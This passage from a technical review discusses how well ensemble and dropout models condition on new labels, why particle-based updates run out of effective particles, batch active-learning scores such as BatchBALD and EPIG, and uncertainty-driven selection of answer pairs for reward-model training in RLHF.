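Kirsch, Kossen and Gal suggest choosing extra labels that should change the predictions a lot. They consider this a more demanding test than dyadic sampling, which in their view measures only how well a model updates on two fixed inputs. They also suggest letting a model choose its own training examples from a pool with duplicates, where a model with poor joint predictions would pick the same example repeatedly. Finally, they propose conditioning on new labels as they are collected and retraining only when the conditioned predictions deteriorate.

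Their early experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a network with dropout. They prepared a sequence of informative images that was enough to reach 90% accuracy with only 70 labels. At each point from 20 labels onward, they conditioned on the next five, using 10,000 dropout masks as particles. These are the average changes from the original network:

| Five extra labels | Accuracy after conditioning | Accuracy after retraining | Log loss after conditioning | Log loss after retraining |
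|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative images | −5.7 points | +2.0 points | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Random images | 0.0 points | +1.8 points | 0.00 | −0.08 |

On random images, conditioning on the new labels was no better than ignoring them. On informative images, conditioning made predictions worse, although retraining on the same labels improved them. The experiment covers only one dataset and one method, dropout, which also made poor joint predictions in *The Neural Testbed*. The results do not show whether the distribution over masks was wrong or 10,000 masks were too few.

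*Efficient Bayesian Updates for Deep Active Learning via Laplace Approximations* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) helps to separate these explanations. The study used pretrained image and text models and represented uncertainty about the last layer's weights as a Gaussian. It compared two ways of updating this Gaussian. The first draws 10,000 sets of weights from it and reweights them. The second moves its center and recomputes its covariance, so it can reach weights that were not among the draws.

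The tests on the three datasets with the most classes started with 100 labels and added between 10 and 100 more. Reweighting the draws made accuracy worse than no update, while moving the Gaussian improved it steadily. Both methods started from the same distribution, so much of the problem probably comes from relying on a fixed set of draws. For the textures dataset, the last layer has about 18,000 weights (384 features times 47 classes), so 10,000 draws cover very little of the space of possible weights.

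The Gaussian also gave the wrong update. With the step size the formula prescribes, the update was too weak to match retraining, so the researchers made the step ten times larger. This suggests the model's joint predictions understated how much it should learn from new labels. The reweighting method had a similar adjustable factor, so the comparison does not test conditioning alone.

### Why particles run out

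Reweighting can choose among existing particles but cannot create new ones. Suppose that on each new input, half the particles give the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, independently of how they did on earlier inputs. A standard measure of how many particles still matter is

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_m w_m\big)^2}{\sum_m w_m^2},$$

which equals $M$ when all $M$ weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. In this example, each label multiplies it by about 0.61 until only a few particles are left:

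| Labels seen | Starting with 10 particles | Starting with 10,000 particles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6,100 |
| 5 | 1 or 2 | 840 |
| 10 | 1 or 2 | 71 |
| 20 | 1 or 2 | A few |

An ideal reasoner also concentrates its weight on fewer functions as evidence accumulates, but the functions it keeps fit all the labels, and the ensemble may have none that do. After 20 labels, the best of ten particles would typically have favored the correct label only 13 or 14 times, and the best of 10,000 about 18 times. The ensemble would still put most of its weight on its best particle and appear nearly certain.

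The number of particles needed therefore grows exponentially with the amount of information in the labels. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal expect deep ensembles to run out of particles sooner than dropout because they have so few members, even if those members are diverse. Real particles usually agree on most inputs, so they run out more slowly, but informative labels are by design those for inputs on which the particles disagree.

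### Choosing a batch of labels

Active learning uses the same conditioning before any labels arrive. A common rule, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), scores each input by the disagreement measure $I(x)$ from the first section, which equals the information its label would provide about which function is right. Retraining after every label is slow, so researchers usually request labels in batches. If they choose the highest-scoring inputs, they may get many near-duplicates.

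In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch and colleagues instead score the whole batch:

$$a(x_1,\dots,x_b) = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b} E_z\big[H(y_i \mid z)\big].$$

Here $H(y_1,\dots,y_b)$ is the entropy of the joint prediction, and $H(y_i \mid z)$ is the entropy of the prediction from one plausible function $z$. For a single input, the formula reduces to BALD.

Suppose there are four equally plausible functions. Two give a photograph's first label a probability of 0.9, and the other two give it 0.1. They make the same predictions for a near-copy of the photograph. For an unrelated photograph, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15, with one function from each of the earlier pairs on either side. The scores in nats are:

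| Batch | Sum of single scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and near-copy | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Photograph and unrelated photograph | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Scoring each input separately favors the near-copy because it counts the same information twice. Once the first label is known, the near-copy's label adds only 0.15 nats, compared with 0.27 for the unrelated photograph's label.

Checking every possible batch would take too long, so the program adds one input at a time, choosing whichever raises the joint score most. Because each input adds less as the batch grows, this procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score if the scores are exact.

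To test the effect of duplicates, Kirsch and colleagues made a version of MNIST with three slightly noisy copies of each training image. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than choosing images at random, while BatchBALD performed well. The gains were smaller on ordinary data. These are the median numbers of labels needed:

| Target | BatchBALD | BALD |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accuracy on MNIST | 90 | 120 |
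| 95% accuracy on MNIST | 200 | 250 |
| 59% accuracy on CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs | 1,170 | 1,330 |

On MNIST, BatchBALD with batches of ten did almost as well as retraining after every label. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, BatchBALD beat random choice but BALD did not. All these models used dropout, which had failed the conditioning test. However, choosing a batch is a different task, because the program needs only a rough idea of which labels would give overlapping information, and it then retrains the network on the real labels.

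The shortage of particles recurs with larger batches. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) notes that the number of draws needed to estimate a joint probability grows exponentially with the batch size. Its method samples imaginary labels for the inputs already in the batch and retrains several copies of the model as if those labels were real. With each copy, it then computes joint probabilities for only two labels at a time. The retraining is practical because the models are logistic regressions on fixed features, which train quickly. Across 11 datasets, the method did better than the other Bayesian batch-selection methods.

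*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (Ober and Diethe, 2025) raises a different objection, that BatchBALD can confuse epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. It proposes scoring the uncertain label probabilities instead of the labels, which also removes the need to list every combination of labels.

### Choosing labels that improve predictions

A label can tell us a lot about a model's functions without improving the predictions anyone needs. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, show that BALD tends to select obscure inputs, and that it can get worse as the pool of candidates grows. Their alternative, expected predictive information gain or EPIG, measures how much a candidate's label $y$ would reveal about the label $y_*$ of a random input $x_*$ from the population of interest:

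$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = E_{x_*}\Big[ d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P(y, y_*)\,\big\|\,\hat P(y)\,\hat P(y_*)\big)\Big].$$

The score is the average divergence between the joint prediction and the product of the marginals. A model that treats labels as independent gives every candidate a score of zero, so it can only choose at random.

The researchers compared the rules on three versions of MNIST, again using dropout. EPIG beat both BALD and random choice on all three. Its lead over BALD was largest on the version where the task was to distinguish 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. The joint predictions for pairs of images therefore contained useful information about which labels were relevant.

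EPIG is still an incomplete test of a joint prediction, because it doesn't measure the direction of the dependence. In the first section, ensemble A predicts that two labels will probably match and ensemble B that they will probably differ, yet both give an EPIG of 0.22 nats. A researcher would choose the same label to collect with either ensemble, but conditioning on it would shift their predictions for the other label in opposite directions. If the researcher retrains the network instead, an error in the direction of the dependence may never show.

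*When, Where, How* (2026) computes the same kind of score using a frozen network for tabular data. It adds each possible label of a candidate to the network's input and measures how the other predictions change, so it needs neither particles nor retraining.

### Choosing answers for people to compare

Developers often show people two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model on these choices, then use it to improve the language model. They usually sample both answers at random. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* tests whether developers can choose more useful pairs by using a reward model that represents its own uncertainty.

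The reward model is an ensemble and not an epinet. It has ten small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, attached to the last layer of Google's Gemini Nano. A penalty keeps each network near its own random starting weights so that the ten remain different. For every prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and the researchers compared four ways of choosing two of them:

- **Passive** sampling picks two at random.
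- **Boltzmann** sampling favors answers with high predicted rewards and uses no estimate of uncertainty.
- **Infomax** picks the pair whose preference probability varies most across the ensemble.
- **Double Thompson sampling** takes the favorite answer of one randomly drawn particle, then draws again until it finds a particle with a different favorite.

A larger reward model based on Gemini Pro simulated human raters. Its choices were noisy, and two choices for the same pair matched only about 62% of the time, the rate expected if people split roughly 75 to 25.

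Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the performance from 30,000 passive comparisons with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting answers already known to be poor. After 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble and a single reward model had similar marginal losses, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss on dyadic batches. These results fit the view that joint predictions matter for exploration, but they don't isolate the effect because the researchers did not try the same selection rule with ensembles of different joint quality.

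Asghari and colleagues extended this work in 2026 with the 100-particle reward model described earlier, and also updated the language model as comparisons arrived. After each batch of 64 comparisons, they trained the particles further instead of reweighting them, which avoids running out of plausible particles. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched a standard method that used 200,000, all collected before training the language model.

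Uncertainty accounts for only part of this tenfold gain. Updating the language model during collection also helped, as did adding a small constant to the training signal to keep performance from collapsing. The paper also projects a 1,000-fold gain at a million comparisons, but this relies on extending the standard method's curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment. The experiment again used simulated raters.

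Their selection rule is essentially infomax, which had done poorly in the long run in the earlier study. The result may have changed because the candidates now came from the improving language model, so fewer comparisons went to poor answers.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives theoretical support for targeting uncertainty about the difference between two rewards. It proves that some earlier strategies can explore inefficiently. It also proves that its own method's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds in a simplified problem without varying prompts.

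Other results are less favorable. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used answers from 30 language models, an ensemble reward model to choose pairs, and another language model as the judge. They then trained new models on the resulting data. These are the improvements over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| How the pairs were chosen | Fine-tuned language model, four tests | Reward model, one test |
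|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best answer under one draw, worst under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For fine-tuning, infomax and double Thompson sampling were worse than random choice. Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling often pairs two strong answers, which provide a weak training signal. Pairs with a large difference in quality worked much better. The results depend partly on the training method. Random choice and double Thompson sampling did much better with two other training methods than with the one in the table, but only on large datasets.

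The infomax result is weak evidence about joint predictions, because this version of the rule does not use them. It computes a range for each answer's reward separately, then combines the ranges. Suppose two answers mean the same thing, and their rewards each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of 0.14, but the rule adds the two deviations and gets 2. It could therefore choose a pair that Asghari and colleagues' version would reject as uninformative. The rule that picks the largest plausible gap uses the same separate ranges and still did well, so choosing good data for fine-tuning does not always require a joint prediction.
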